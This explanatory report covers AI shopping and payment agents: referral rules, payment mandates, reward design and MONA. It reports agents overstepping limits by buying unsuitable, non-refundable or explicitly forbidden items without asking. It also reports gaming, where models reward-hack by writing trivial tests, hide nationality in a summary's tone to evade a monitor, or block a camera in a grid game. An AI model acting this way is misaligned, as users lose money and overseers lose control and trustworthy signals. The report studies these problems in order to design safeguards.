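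Planted errors such as a duplicate invoice or an extra zero test whether the reviewer is paying attention. Testing judgement about long-run value requires a different error, such as an order for the $10 part when the screen also shows its 20% failure rate, the cost of each failure, and the $12 part that seldom fails. A reviewer who still approves the $10 part is probably judging by price, as the agent did.

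## Which transactions should wait for a person

People may miss more problems as requests accumulate, so an agent that asks about everything can use up the attention its principal needs for a few risky payments. A simple alternative is to refer a transaction to a person when the expected loss a review would prevent exceeds the cost of the review. The shopping agents tested in *Preference Is Not Permission* stopped at a stated price limit, but departed from this rule by often buying non-refundable or unsuitable items without asking. In late 2026, payers can set controls on how much an agent pays, to whom and when, but these controls can't distinguish good purchases from bad ones.

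### Comparing the likely loss with the cost of a review

Let q be the chance that a purchase is wrong, L the loss if it goes through, c the chance that a reviewer catches it, and r the cost of the review. The agent should refer the purchase when

q × c × L > r

Suppose the reviewer's time is worth $30 an hour and the reviewer catches 60% of wrong purchases. That is about the share of overreach that people refused in Yan's experiment when every action needed their approval. The table applies the rule to a $5 refill of washing-up liquid and a $400 hotel booking.

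| | $5 refill | $400 booking, non-refundable | $400 booking, free cancellation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance it is wrong (q) | 2% | 5% | 5% |
| Average loss if wrong (L) | $5 | $400 | $21.90 |
| Expected loss a review prevents | 6 cents | $12 | 66 cents |
| Cost of the review (r) | 17 cents (20 seconds) | $1 (2 minutes) | $1 (2 minutes) |
| Refer to a person? | No | Yes | No |

With free cancellation, the agent should book without asking, because most mistakes cost little. In the last column, the user has weeks to spot a mistake, cancels 95% of wrong bookings in time and spends $2 worth of time on each cancellation. The average loss per wrong booking is 0.95 × $2 + 0.05 × $400 = $21.90. But if the user would cancel fewer than about 92% of wrong bookings before the deadline, the agent should ask first.

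A rough estimate of q is often enough to decide. The non-refundable booking should wait for approval if more than one in 240 such bookings is wrong, while the refill should wait only if more than about one in 18 refills is wrong.

Reviewers can also do harm by refusing good purchases. If they refuse 10% of good bookings, each worth $20 more than the alternative, a review costs another $1.90 on average. The non-refundable booking should still wait, because $12 is well above the total cost of $2.90.

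The expected loss from a transaction has to include its later costs. A standing order for one refill a month costs $60 over a year, so reviewing it once prevents an expected loss of up to 72 cents for 17 cents of the reviewer's time. The person should therefore approve the standing order and let the 12 refills go through without separate approval.

Price can also understate the possible loss, as with the $60 office printer that ends up costing $220 more than its $140 rival. With a 5% chance of such a mistake and a 60% chance of catching it, a review would be worth $6.60. But if the approval screen shows only the printer and its price, the reviewer has almost no chance of catching the mistake, and the review is worth almost nothing. Adding cartridge prices to the screen would then help more than adding another approval step.

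### What people would let an agent buy

*Preference Is Not Permission* comes from ZOZO Research, part of a Japanese online fashion retailer. The researchers built 270 written cases from Amazon clothing reviews and Booking.com hotel reviews. Each case described a shopper with a particular concern, such as whether clothes fit, and one item the agent could buy.

In the most favourable version of each case, the item suited the shopper's taste, the product information settled their concern, they could return the item or cancel the booking, the price was normal and nothing was about to sell out. The researchers then changed one factor at a time, or several together in some versions. They kept the item and the request the same, so any change in the answers must have come from those factors.

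Fifteen annotators acted as the shopper and chose the most they would let the agent do. One annotator judged all 270 cases and the others judged 60 each, so each case had four or five answers.

| Case | Don't buy | Confirm first | Buy automatically |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everything favourable | 6% | 52% | 41% |
| Poor match to the shopper's taste | 24% | 47% | 29% |
| Unexplained bargain from a seller with no ratings | 39% | 37% | 24% |

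Even in the most favourable case, 37 of 63 answers withheld automatic purchase. Withholding it can be reasonable because a short review can save more than it costs. In the clothing cases, returning an item costs about $8 in postage. If there is a 5% chance of a wrong purchase and a 60% chance that a reviewer would catch it, a 20-second review would cost 17 cents and prevent an expected loss of 24 cents. Across all the cases, annotators allowed automatic purchase in about half of their answers on hotels but a quarter of those on clothing. Free cancellation may be one reason, but people may also care more about choosing their own clothes.

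The annotators agreed most about reversibility and least about price and taste. When a sale was final, nearly all of them wanted to confirm it first, in line with the referral rule.

### What the agents did

Sixteen models judged the same kinds of cases under five standing instructions. The most cautious instruction told the agent to ask if it had any doubt, and the most permissive told it to buy the best match without checking. The researchers counted putting an item in the cart as buying, but in 97% of the decisions counted as buying, the agent went on to the checkout or the purchase.

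Under the three more permissive instructions, agents largely ignored price as long as it was below the shopper's limit. They bought 91% to 99% of the time at prices from 12% to 90% of the limit. When the price was 20% above the limit, they bought only 0.4% of the time.

The agents were partly just following instructions, because the limit was the most the shopper wanted to spend without being asked. Each agent also saw only one item, so the result doesn't show that it would pick a $90 hoodie over an equally good one at $12. But it does mean a generous limit gives little protection against paying too much. Agents instructed to check if unsure were more sensitive to price. They bought clothing 72% of the time when it was priced at 12% of the limit and 49% of the time when it was priced at 90%.

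When an item was a poor match for the shopper's taste, the agents still bought it 89% of the time. The more careful Gemini models did so 57% to 77% of the time. Only 29% of people's answers allowed such purchases.

Agents paid more attention to the product information. Under the most permissive instruction, they declined to buy about 60% of the time when the information was missing or reviews conflicted. When the evidence was weak, a low-stock warning raised the purchase rate by an average of 12 percentage points. In 60% of all purchases on weak evidence, the agent had reported that the evidence was missing or conflicting, so better reading would not have prevented those purchases.

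The agents departed furthest from the referral rule on final sales. With the most cautious instruction, they held back from buying 92% of final-sale clothes and 81% of non-refundable hotel rooms. With the most permissive one, the figures fell to 17% and 10%. A user who tells an agent to stop asking about refills may therefore also stop it from asking about a $400 non-refundable room.

With the main prompt, agents chose the middle option, asking for confirmation, in only 4% of cases, while people chose it in about half. In that prompt, the user had delegated the purchase and did not want interruptions unless they were truly necessary. Other instructions made agents ask more often but also made them too cautious. With the most cautious instructions, agents often held back from purchases that people would have allowed.

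### Three ways to decide when to ask

One remedy in the study is a second, cheaper model that checks before each purchase whether the product information settles the shopper's concern. It reads only the concern and that information. If the concern isn't settled, the system asks for confirmation instead of making the purchase.

The researchers applied this check to decisions the agents had already made. Under the most permissive instruction, it produced 181 approval requests, compared with 657 if the agents had asked about every purchase. At 20 seconds per request, the reviewer's work would fall from about 3 hours 40 minutes to one hour. The check stopped every purchase on weak evidence and interrupted only 2% of purchases with good evidence. Relying on the agent's own reading of the evidence would have caught only 60% of the weak cases.

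These figures probably overstate how well the check works, because the researchers deliberately removed or contradicted the evidence it looks for, and real product pages may be vaguer. The check also estimates only how likely a purchase is to be wrong, not how much a mistake would cost. It would approve a non-refundable $400 room with a convincing description but hold a poorly described $5 refill. Multiplying its estimate by the unrecoverable part of the price would bring it closer to the referral rule.

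Another remedy is to learn each person's rules from their own answers. The researchers fitted a logit model to factors such as price and reversibility. After 30 to 40 of a person's answers, it predicted with a median accuracy of 79% whether they would allow an automatic purchase in a new case. Models trained on a person's own answers correctly predicted their exact choice among the three options 55% to 93% of the time, compared with 30% to 68% for models trained on other people's answers.

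The learned rules are not yet accurate enough to replace approval. Across all fifteen annotators, they were right 82% of the time on average, while always predicting each person's most common answer was right 68% of the time. When the rules allowed an automatic purchase, the person agreed only 63% of the time, so more than a third of those purchases would have been overreach. The rules also failed to carry over between kinds of purchase. For the annotator who judged every case, accuracy was 83% to 91% within clothing or hotels, but 31% to 32% when rules learned on one were applied to the other, about the same as guessing among three answers.

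The researchers also wrote each person's learned rules as a policy card, a short list of instructions such as confirming before buying a non-returnable item. They added the card to the agent's prompt and measured how often the agent bought automatically when the person had withheld permission.

| Model | Unauthorised purchases without a card | With a card |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 42% | 11% |
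| GPT-5.5 | 51% | 17% |
| GPT-5 mini | 74% | 20% |
| Qwen3-Next-80B | 87% | 48% |

All sixteen models improved, by 35 percentage points on average. Part of the gain came from asking for confirmation more often, in 32% of cases instead of 4%. Agents also missed more of the purchases that the person would have allowed, up from 15% to 36%. The researchers had fitted each card to the same cases they used in the test, so the results show how well models follow a card, but not how well the card would work on new purchases. In Yan's experiment, people who wrote their own rules had the weakest protection, so learning rules from answers may work better, but no study has compared the two directly.

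The study measures what people said they would allow for an imaginary shopper, and none of them lost money or had to return anything. The researchers recruited these annotators from their own professional and academic network. Agreement between annotators was low, at about 0.25, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Some of the disagreement reflects lasting differences between people, because each person's answers helped predict their other answers. However, nobody judged the same case twice, so the study did not measure how stable the answers were. The cases were short written cards, and the models did not include Claude, GPT-6 or Gemini 4. The broad patterns, such as the difference between price limits and final sales, are more useful than the exact rates.

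### What payers can set in late 2026

Payment systems already let people fix some conditions in advance. The most detailed public example is Google's Agent Payments Protocol (AP2). Google announced this open standard in September 2025 and has since donated it to the FIDO Alliance, an industry body for secure sign-in. Its specification, *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)*, uses two signed mandates. The checkout mandate shows the merchant what the agent may buy, and the payment mandate authorises the payment.

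AP2 allows both per-transaction approval and approval in advance. If the user is present, they see the final order and approve it. If they are absent, they approve a set of conditions beforehand, and the agent later completes a purchase that meets them. The *Agent Payments Protocol Documentation* gives examples such as buying a pair of shoes when the price drops below $100 and getting two concert tickets near the stage for no more than $1,000.

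Before the user leaves, the agent must repeat back what it thinks they want, and the user must confirm with a fingerprint or similar check. Ordinary code, not a language model, must display the mandate and test each purchase against its conditions. This makes the limits hard to bypass through persuasion, but the agent still drafts the mandate, and a user who approves a bad draft may authorise many bad purchases at once.

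AP2's *Payment Mandate* lists the conditions that a payer can set. For the monthly refill, they might look like this:

| Condition | Possible setting for the refill |
|---|---|
| Amount of each payment | Up to $6 |
| Total budget | $60 |
| Frequency | Monthly, at most 12 times |
| Allowed payees | One named shop |
| Allowed payment methods | One card |
| Payment dates | 1 January to 31 December |

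If the shop raised its price to $6, the budget would stop the agent after ten refills. A checkout mandate can also list the allowed merchants, the acceptable products and the quantity of each, such as one pair of red or blue shoes and one pair of socks.

None of these conditions sends a purchase to a person because of its expected loss. A user can approximate this by setting a low limit on each payment, so that the agent has to ask the user to approve anything larger. The merchant can also require the user's confirmation, for example if the request doesn't name a specific product. That should help with unclear orders, but a merchant has little reason to question an unwise purchase that it can easily supply.

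Google brought similar controls to ordinary shoppers in November 2026. Woodward (2026), in *Put Gemini to work for you*, announced that Tasks, which lets the Gemini assistant carry out chores, was free in six countries, with some newer features starting in the United States. Newsroom America's *Google's Gemini Can Now Book Appointments, Pay Bills and Order Groceries* (2026) reports that purchases use AP2 and that users can set a hard spending cap in advance and get receipts.

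Google Wallet is adding a page where users can view and manage purchases made through Gemini (Rao and AssembleDebug, 2026, *Google Wallet adds Agents for Gemini purchases, starting with US profiles*). A user who checks the page after a purchase may still be able to return an unsuitable phone charger, but can't get a refund for a non-refundable room.

Companies that pay many suppliers need to watch the combined total of their spending limits. According to the documentation of Dakota, a payments provider, each approved payee can have its own budget, so adding a payee increases what the agent can spend. Dakota therefore lets a customer add a payee only if the rule also limits the total amount or the number of payments. Removing a payee is always allowed because it can only reduce spending.

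*AESP* (Jian Sheng Wang, 2026) proposes a protocol for digital-currency payments in which code runs eight checks, including limits on amounts and a review of the first payment to a new recipient. Payments that fail a check go to the user's phone or browser for approval. Raising a spending limit requires a fingerprint or face scan, so a hijacked agent can't simply raise its own limit.

The protocol is meant to block at least 90% of unauthorised payments while stopping or referring at most 5% of legitimate ones. Wang presents these targets as hypotheses and includes a plan for testing them. If 20 of 1,000 payments were unauthorised, meeting them would mean blocking at least 18 and interrupting at most 49 legitimate ones. Asking a person to approve every payment would mean 1,000 requests.

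A newer standard, the Legal Context Protocol, records the terms an agent accepts before it buys. PYMNTS's *Legal Context Protocol Logs the Terms AI Agents Accept* (2026) reports that the protocol also holds higher-risk choices until a person approves them. That review could catch a no-refund clause, which a spending cap would miss.

### What a mandate records and what it cannot judge

AP2's signed mandates and receipts link a payment to a particular order and preserve evidence of what the user and the companies involved saw. If a merchant charges $300 for an order the user approved at $200, the records should settle the dispute. They are less useful when the agent buys exactly what the mandate allows and the user regrets it.

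Fortune's *Google can track exactly how your agent spends your money* (2026) gives the example of a user who tells an agent to find a shirt for less than $30 but not buy it. The agent orders one anyway. The retailer has a record of the order, the agent's provider has the instruction and the payment service has the charge, but nothing connects the charge to the task. The agent may have used permission the user granted weeks earlier for something else.

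AP2 reduces this risk by requiring a checkout mandate for each order and recommending that advance permissions expire as soon as the task allows. But if an earlier mandate for shirts under $30 is still valid, the new order could pass every check. To prevent this, the instruction not to buy would have to become a condition that the merchant can see.

The AI AGENT Act, a bill introduced in the US Senate in July 2026, would generally require agents that act for users to keep real-time records. Fortune reports that the bill would not expressly require evidence linking the records of all the companies involved. Even complete records would show only that the user gave permission, not that the purchase was worth making.

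Some judgements could become conditions in a mandate. AP2 lets developers define new conditions, and a sample order in its documentation includes a 30-day return policy, so a rule that allows only returnable goods seems feasible. The agent could then book a refundable room by itself and ask before booking a non-refundable one. A condition for whether a part will fail in three months would be much harder to write, because the order doesn't contain that information.

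A price limit can force an agent to make the worse choice. A mandate that allows up to $11 per part would permit a $10 part that often fails and block a $12 part that costs less in the long run. Naming the supplier of the $12 part as the only allowed payee would fix this, but someone must first compare the failure rates, and again if the supplier's quality changes.

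## Rewards and instructions that favour long-run value

Mandates and spending limits restrict what an agent may buy, but the agent still chooses within them. Developers can influence those choices through training rewards, and principals can influence them by giving the agent better information about what they want. Rewarding later results in training has improved agents that run shops and bargain with customers. But late rewards make it harder to learn which decision led to them, and they still omit whatever nobody measures.

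### Strong pay for the task that is easy to measure

Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, modelled a worker who divides effort among several tasks, when the employer can measure only some of them. The worker's pay is

pay = α × measured result + β

where β (beta) is a fixed wage and α (alpha) is the strength of the bonus. If the tasks compete for the same hours, a larger α draws effort away from the tasks that the employer can't measure. One of their examples is a proposal to pay teachers according to test scores, which critics feared would lead teachers to neglect creative thinking.

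Suppose someone running a shop has ten hours a day to divide between selling (s hours) and keeping existing customers happy (h hours). In dollars, the two tasks bring in

profit today = 20s − s²

later profit from retention = 20h − h²

Five hours of selling and five hours of retention work earn $75 + $75 = $150, while ten hours of selling earn $100. But a worker who gets a share of today's profit and nothing for retention will spend all ten hours selling, even if the share is 1%.

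The employer may therefore do better to pay a fixed wage and ask for an even split. Holmstrom and Milgrom proved a similar result for a homeowner who can measure whether a builder finishes on time but not whether the builder attends to detail. If the work is worthless without attention to detail, the best contract of this form has no bonus for finishing on time. The result assumes that people will do some work without a bonus and will follow instructions about how to divide it.

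The same model could explain why fast-food chains give franchisees stronger sales incentives than managers of company-owned restaurants. Franchisees keep at least 90% of their sales, while the managers typically get no explicit bonus for sales or profit. A franchisee also owns the restaurant's future earnings, so a strong incentive to sell today is less likely to lead to neglect. *Pay For Performance and Beyond*, Holmström's Nobel lecture (2016), describes how his work moved from pay alone to the many non-financial tools that firms use.

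A training score can affect a language model much as a bonus affects a worker. Wang and Huang (2026) apply the multitask model to AI agents in *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation*. They use λ (lambda), a number between 0 and 1, for how far the evaluation, rather than the principal's real goal, drives the agent's behaviour. If the evaluation covers only selling and values it correctly, the agent gives selling its full weight and retention a weight of 1 − λ. In the shop example, it then spends 10 / (2 − λ) hours selling.

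| λ | Hours selling | Hours on retention | Total profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5.0 | 5.0 | $150 |
| 0.5 | 6.7 | 3.3 | $144 |
| 0.8 | 8.3 | 1.7 | $128 |
| 1 | 10.0 | 0 | $100 |

An agent whose goal partly matches the owner's therefore loses much less than one that optimises only its score. Wang and Huang suggest estimating λ by comparing an agent's behaviour with and without evaluation.

They also argue that the problem grows as agents gain tools, because evaluators have to check how each tool works with the others. If every pair of tools matters, an agent with five tools has 15 qualities to check and one with 20 tools has 210. They support this with theory rather than an experiment, and they count trivial qualities the same as crucial ones. Their proof also assumes that the evaluation covers some qualities and misses the rest entirely. A profit figure taken late enough would reflect both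 selling and retention, so it need not distort the split between them.

### Deferred pay for an agent that owns nothing

Employers can address the same problem by making a bonus depend on later results, which works only if the worker wants the money. One method is deferred pay, where the employer holds back part of the bonus until those results arrive. For example, a salesperson who earns $100 for signing up a customer might get $50 now and the other $50 a year later if the customer stays. Another is a clawback, where the employer recovers a bonus already paid if the results turn out badly.

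An AI agent owns nothing, so its principal can't fine it. The closest equivalent is for the developer to delay the training score. In the first section's example, supplier A sells a $10 part that often fails, and supplier B sells a more reliable one for $12. A score of minus the price, given at checkout, favours A. If the developer waits and also deducts $15 for each failure, the average scores are −13.00 for A and −12.30 for B, so training favours B. Unlike the investors in Stein's model, a developer can commit to waiting.

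A clawback is harder to imitate in training, because cancelling the checkout score after training has used it doesn't remove the habit it reinforced. The developer would have to go back to an earlier version of the model or train the habit away with new examples.

Delayed scores are also noisy, because a good supplier sometimes sends a bad part. With failure rates of 20% and 2%, the agent would need about 330 purchases from each supplier before the average difference of 70 cents was twice its standard error. A simulation can produce those purchases quickly, but it is useful only if its failure rates are realistic. Training on real parts that take three months to fail would be very slow.

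Another option is to hold the developer or operator liable, since they have money to lose. Suppose an operator earns $1 per order and must pay half the cost of each failure. On average, it then loses 50 cents per order from A and earns 85 cents per order from B, so it has a reason to deploy an agent that chooses B. Liability affects the agent only indirectly, through new training, instructions or limits. An operator could also protect itself by asking the customer to approve every order, which would leave the customer to spot the bad supplier.

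### Training shop and sales agents on later results

Several projects from 2026 train agents on results that arrive after many decisions. Raghuvanshi, Vedere and Wang (2026), in *StoreBench*, created a simulated clothing store in which an agent handles stock, prices, orders and returns for 30 to 365 days. Its score is

score = 0.7 × business + 0.2 × service + 0.1 × attendance

The business part measures growth in net assets on a scale from 0 to 1. The service part measures on-time shipping and the handling of returns. At the end, the software fines the store for unshipped orders and adds penalties for ignored returns, so the agent can't gain by leaving these costs unpaid.

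The researchers trained a fairly small model, Qwen3.5-27B, on five tasks and tested it on others. Its average score rose from 0.136 to 0.373, a large improvement but still below the 0.463 scored by a simple program that ships every order and makes no other decisions. DeepSeek-V4-Pro, the best of seven leading models, scored 0.700 without this training.

All the tasks used the same catalogue and hidden market, so the model may have learned about this particular store as well as about running stores in general. StoreBench also produces a training signal during each period of the simulation, so the improvement doesn't show what training on the final score alone could achieve.

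Human experts averaged 0.708. Their business score was slightly lower than DeepSeek's (0.599 against 0.614), but their service score was higher (0.944 against 0.852). If good service brings customers back after the simulation ends, the experts may have left the store in better condition. The comparison somewhat favours the experts, because they could retry a task once.

A score that covers more of the business also gives an agent more ways to exploit it. Raghuvanshi and colleagues audited 756 earlier runs, looked for loopholes in the code and closed those they found. They then wrote a program that tries every closed loophole, and it now scores only about 0.04. The test doesn't rule out loopholes that nobody has found.

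In some sales, a quick deal can prevent a better one. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Sell*, trained an agent to sell several similar products to several buyers. Each buyer wants only one product, and the agent has too few messages to bargain fully with everyone. Suppose each product costs the seller $10 and the buyers would pay at most:

| | Product X | Product Y |
|---|---|---|
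| First buyer | $30 | $60 |
| Second buyer | $28 | $35 |

If the agent accepts an early $30 offer for X from the first buyer, it can make at most $45 in total, because the second buyer will pay only $35 for Y. Selling Y to the first buyer and X to the second would make $68.

Liu and colleagues rewarded the agent only for total profit at the end, not for matching buyers with products. It still learned to match them better, and it equalled or outperformed much larger models on both profit and matching. This is good evidence that a reward given only at the end can teach an agent to pass up a quick gain. But no customers return after the negotiation, so the reward gives the agent no reason to protect their goodwill.

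### Which decision earned the reward

It is hard to tell from a single late score which decisions were good. GRPO, a common reinforcement learning method, compares a run's final score with the average score of other runs that started from the same point. If a shop finishes with $15,000 and the average is $12,000, training reinforces everything the agent did that year, including its bad purchases. A developer who used *MerchantBench* for training would face an extreme form of this problem, because Shi and colleagues give no reward before the final count.

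*Hindsight Credit Assignment for Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) proposes that the model review a successful run and judge which actions contributed to it. *ProCredit* (2026) checks after each turn how much progress the agent has made, and credits the turn that produced it. Adding the progress to the score for the whole run didn't help, and giving early turns less credit made performance worse. If an agent spends January finding a reliable supplier, that work may deserve much of the credit for December's profit, so discounting it could teach the agent to undervalue such work.

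Frequent scores can bring back short-term optimisation if they measure the wrong thing. Suppose the reward is each day's change in cash, and a $100 crate of cans will bring in $20 a day for ten days, starting today. The calculation is the same as for the disputed refund in the first section, so with a discount factor below about 0.83 a day, the agent would learn not to buy the crate.

Developers of trading agents must also choose the period over which they measure results. *Trading-R1* (2025) scores each decision by the share's return over a fixed period after the decision, minus the market's return over the same period and a trading cost. If a share rises 6% while the market rises 5%, the agent gets credit for 1%, less the trading cost. This removes the reward for simply owning shares in a rising market. But if the period were five days, a loss on the sixth day would not affect the score.

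The survey *Agentic Trading* (2026) warns that trained agents can exploit flaws in a simulated market, such as trading costs set too low, and then fail in a real one.

### MONA: a short-sighted agent with a far-sighted overseer

The designs so far lead the agent to consider later results. *MONA* (Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval), by Farquhar, Varma and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2025), takes nearly the opposite approach. It trains the agent to optimise only its next step and has an overseer judge how useful that step will be later.

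Ordinary reinforcement learning favours the action with the highest

reward now + γ × next reward + γ² × the reward after that + …

MONA favours the action with the highest

reward now + approval

where approval is the overseer's estimate of how much the step improves future prospects. Later rewards don't count, as if γ were 0. Suppose a shop agent is considering a $5 refund. The immediate reward is −5, but if the overseer thinks that keeping the customer is worth $20, the refund scores 15. Refusing scores 0, so the agent learns to grant the refund even though training ignores what the customer later spends.

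MONA aims to prevent multi-step reward hacking, in which an agent sets up an undesirable way to earn a reward several steps later. For example, an agent that writes the rules for rating suppliers, and is later rewarded based on those ratings, could learn to write lenient rules. Under MONA, the later reward is not used to train how the agent writes the rules.

Farquhar and colleagues tested this with invented applications for a $5,000 loan. A Gemini 1.5 Flash model first summarised each application, and a monitor penalised any mention of the applicant's nationality in the summary. The model then decided whether to accept the application, seeing only its summary. It gained a point when its decision matched the correct answer in the data and lost a point when it didn't.

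The researchers had rigged the data so that nationality predicted the correct answer every time, while the applicant's income and expenses predicted it 70% of the time. The best possible average score without using nationality was therefore

0.7 × 1 + 0.3 × (−1) = 0.4

With ordinary reinforcement learning, the model scored above 0.4 without triggering the monitor. It had learned to hint at nationality through the tone of the summary, describing the same finances more negatively for an English applicant than for a Welsh one. When the researchers changed only the stated nationality, its performance fell sharply. The MONA model scored about 0.4, and changing the nationality did not affect its performance.

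The monitor seems to have contributed little to this result. In one run, the researchers accidentally rewarded the model for mentioning nationality, and the ordinary model still hid it in the tone. The difference arose because the reward for the final decision no longer shaped the summary.

### What MONA costs, and what happens when the overseer is wrong

The researchers wanted the lower score in the loan experiment, but in a business a lower score could mean losing good strategies too. A MONA agent has no reason to learn a plan whose benefits the overseer doesn't recognise, even if the plan would make a lot of money. Farquhar and colleagues did not recommend the method for the systems of early 2025, though that advice predates most of the payment and trading agents described here.

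MONA doesn't always reduce true performance. In a coding experiment, a model wrote tests and then earned a reward for writing a program that passed them. Ordinary training taught it to write trivial tests. The model trained with MONA earned less reward but wrote better programs, as measured by a separate set of tests.

If the overseer judges badly, the agent learns the overseer's mistakes. In the supplier example, correct approval would be −3.00 for A and −0.30 for B, which gives total scores of −13.00 and −12.30. Suppose the overseer thinks A's parts fail about 7% of the time and so sets A's approval at −1.00. A then scores −11.00, so the agent learns to buy from A. The later failures don't correct this, because training ignores them. Random errors may partly cancel out over many purchases, but the agent would learn a consistent bias.

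Farquhar and colleagues studied poor approval in a small grid game. The agent should push one block into a hole, but it can earn more by blocking a camera and pushing in two. When approval was very noisy, the agent had to optimise over more steps to do the task well, which also made it more likely to block the camera. A developer can choose a horizon between one step and the whole task, but usually won't know how many steps a hidden trick takes.

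Using real outcomes to improve the approval would undo much of the protection. In one version of the loan experiment, the researchers based approval on the decision that a fixed copy of the model made from each summary. The agent learned to influence that copy through tone, and nationality affected the decisions again. An overseer may still research extensively before judging a step. For purchases, the overseer could study suppliers' failure rates, but should not score each order by how it turned out.

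Unlike a person approving a payment, MONA's overseer scores actions during training, so the agent learns from the judgement and a slow, careful review does not delay a purchase. But the agent still has an incentive to make a step look better than it is. If the overseers approved overreach as readily as the participants in Yan's experiment did, training could make overreach more common.

The MONA test that most resembled a real market was inconclusive. Two agents bid against each other in a series of auctions, and Farquhar and colleagues expected ordinary training to teach them to take turns winning at very low prices. The agents tried this but didn't settle on it, and they ended up bidding to their limits under both ordinary training and MONA. The researchers suspect the training set-up was at fault, so the result doesn't show whether MONA would prevent the kind of collusion that patient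 trading algorithms can learn.

### Paying traders to wait

Sometimes an agent avoids a long-term investment because its return is low. In a prediction market, traders buy contracts that pay $1 if an event happens. If a contract costs 93 cents and the event has a 95% chance of happening, the expected gain is about 2.2%, whether the contract settles in four days or two years. A safe investment might earn 8% over two years, so a sensible trader would not buy the two-year contract.

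Maresca (2026), in *Can Interest-Bearing Positions Solve the Long-Horizon Problem in Prediction Markets?*, tested whether paying interest on contracts would change this. The study simulated 400 markets, each with ten GPT-5.2 traders who had $10,000 apiece. The event in each market had a true probability of 5% or 95%, and every trader received imperfect evidence about it. Traders could buy and sell contracts over ten rounds and put the rest of their money in a safe or a risky investment. Maresca varied whether the event would settle in four days or two years, and whether contracts earned interest at the safe investment's rate.

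| | 4 days, no interest | 2 years, no interest | 4 days, interest | 2 years, interest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of wealth in contracts | 74.9% | 16.9% | 74.4% | 61.6% |
| Average price error (percentage points) | 2.0 | 2.8 | 2.0 | 2.1 |
| Gap between buying and selling prices | 1.3 cents | 2.7 cents | 1.1 cents | 2.3 cents |

Without interest, the longer wait greatly reduced the money in the market but increased the price error by only 0.72 percentage points. An economic model had predicted an error of about six points. Interest removed about 83% of the extra error and restored most of the money. In the example above, 8% interest on the 93-cent contract would raise its expected return over two years to about 10%, more than the safe investment would return.

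The traders evidently took the time until settlement into account, so the fact that they invested little when they earned no interest doesn't show myopia. Before retraining an agent that avoids slow investments, a principal should therefore check what else the money could earn. The delay still had some effect when interest was paid, since the gap between buying and selling prices stayed wide.

Nobody had to wait two years in the experiment, and the prompts stated what the other investments would earn. Maresca also left out traders with low risk tolerance because they had rarely bought contracts in early trials. The results may therefore overstate how strongly earning interest would attract cautious agents.

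### Showing an agent what you want

An agent may also choose badly because its principal described what they want poorly. In *Should I State or Should I Show?*, Ellis and Huang (2026) give the example of a traveller who asks for the cheapest flight from Melbourne to Washington and gets one with an extremely long layover. They tested whether an agent could learn more from people's earlier choices than from their written instructions.

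The researchers had 267 Americans choose between 13 pairs of lotteries, such as a sure payment and a chance of a larger one. Participants spent at least a minute writing a prompt that described their preferences. They then made 13 new choices, which agents running on Claude Opus 4.5 tried to predict. Participants' bonuses could depend on an agent's choices, so they had a reason to take care.

| Information given to the agent | New choices predicted correctly |
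|---|---|
| Nothing about the person | 65% |
| The person's written prompt | 71% |
| A prompt that Claude wrote from the person's choices | 73% |
| The person's 13 earlier choices | 74% |

Choices had a reliable but small advantage over written prompts, of less than half a decision out of 13. Two well-chosen questions were enough to match the prompts. The prompt that Claude wrote did almost as well as the choices, so the main problem seems to have been that people found their preferences hard to describe. Results with GPT-5.4 as the agent were similar, although the prompts it wrote were less useful than Claude's.

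Choices gave better predictions for 46% of participants, prompts did for 28%, and the two tied for the rest. When participants were asked to pick one of the two agents, 56% of those for whom it mattered picked the one that worked better for them, which is not clearly better than guessing.

When the two kinds of information conflicted, Claude followed the written prompt in 67% of cases and GPT-5.4 did so in 49%.

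Lotteries that pay out immediately can't show how much someone values the future, but a similar method with delayed payments might. A shop owner could choose between $100 today and $20 in each of ten months, starting now. Choosing the monthly payments implies a discount factor above about 0.83 a month. If the owner would then take $130 today over the same monthly payments, the factor is below about 0.90. These two answers would give the agent a usable range for the discount factor, which few owners could state in a prompt themselves.

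An agent may copy a person's mistakes. Someone who habitually buys the cheap printer and then pays for expensive cartridges might choose differently if they saw the total cost. Ellis and Huang note that people's choices may diverge from their stated preferences when they favour the present too strongly. The policy cards in *Preference Is Not Permission* turn a person's answers into written rules, which the person can at least read and correct.

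### Choosing a design

These designs act on different parts of the problem, and none of the experiments compares them directly.

| Design | What it changes | Evidence | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| A weaker reward for the task that is easy to measure | The measure | Economic theory and patterns in human pay | The agent may do the measured task badly too |
| A reward based on later results | The horizon, and often the measure | Better results in a simulated store and in bargaining | Training is slow, and the score still omits some costs |
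| Liability for the operator | Who bears the loss | Economic theory about people and firms | The operator becomes too cautious or passes decisions to the customer |
| MONA | The horizon, with foresight from an overseer | Less reward hacking in three small test settings | The agent learns the overseer's errors |
| Interest on slow investments | The return from waiting | 400 simulated markets | Somebody has to pay the interest, and it may be too low |
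| Past choices in place of a prompt | The agent's information | 267 people choosing between lotteries | The agent copies the person's bad habits |

The right choice depends on why the agent is spending badly. If its reward counts only the purchase price, a longer horizon changes nothing, because the price of a part is the same however long the developer waits. The reward has to include the cost of failure. If the agent has the right goal but doesn't know the failure rates, a table of those rates would help more than new training. Similarly, sharing information in the simulated supply chain made agents' orders steadier without changing their goals.

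Delayed rewards conflict more directly with MONA, because they train the agent on outcomes that MONA deliberately excludes. Delayed rewards suit results that a firm can count and an agent can't easily fake, such as broken parts or returned goods. MONA makes more sense when an agent could influence the later score, for example by writing the reviews that determine its own reward. It requires an overseer who can recognise a good decision in advance, and for many purchases that means somebody must already know which supplier's parts will last.
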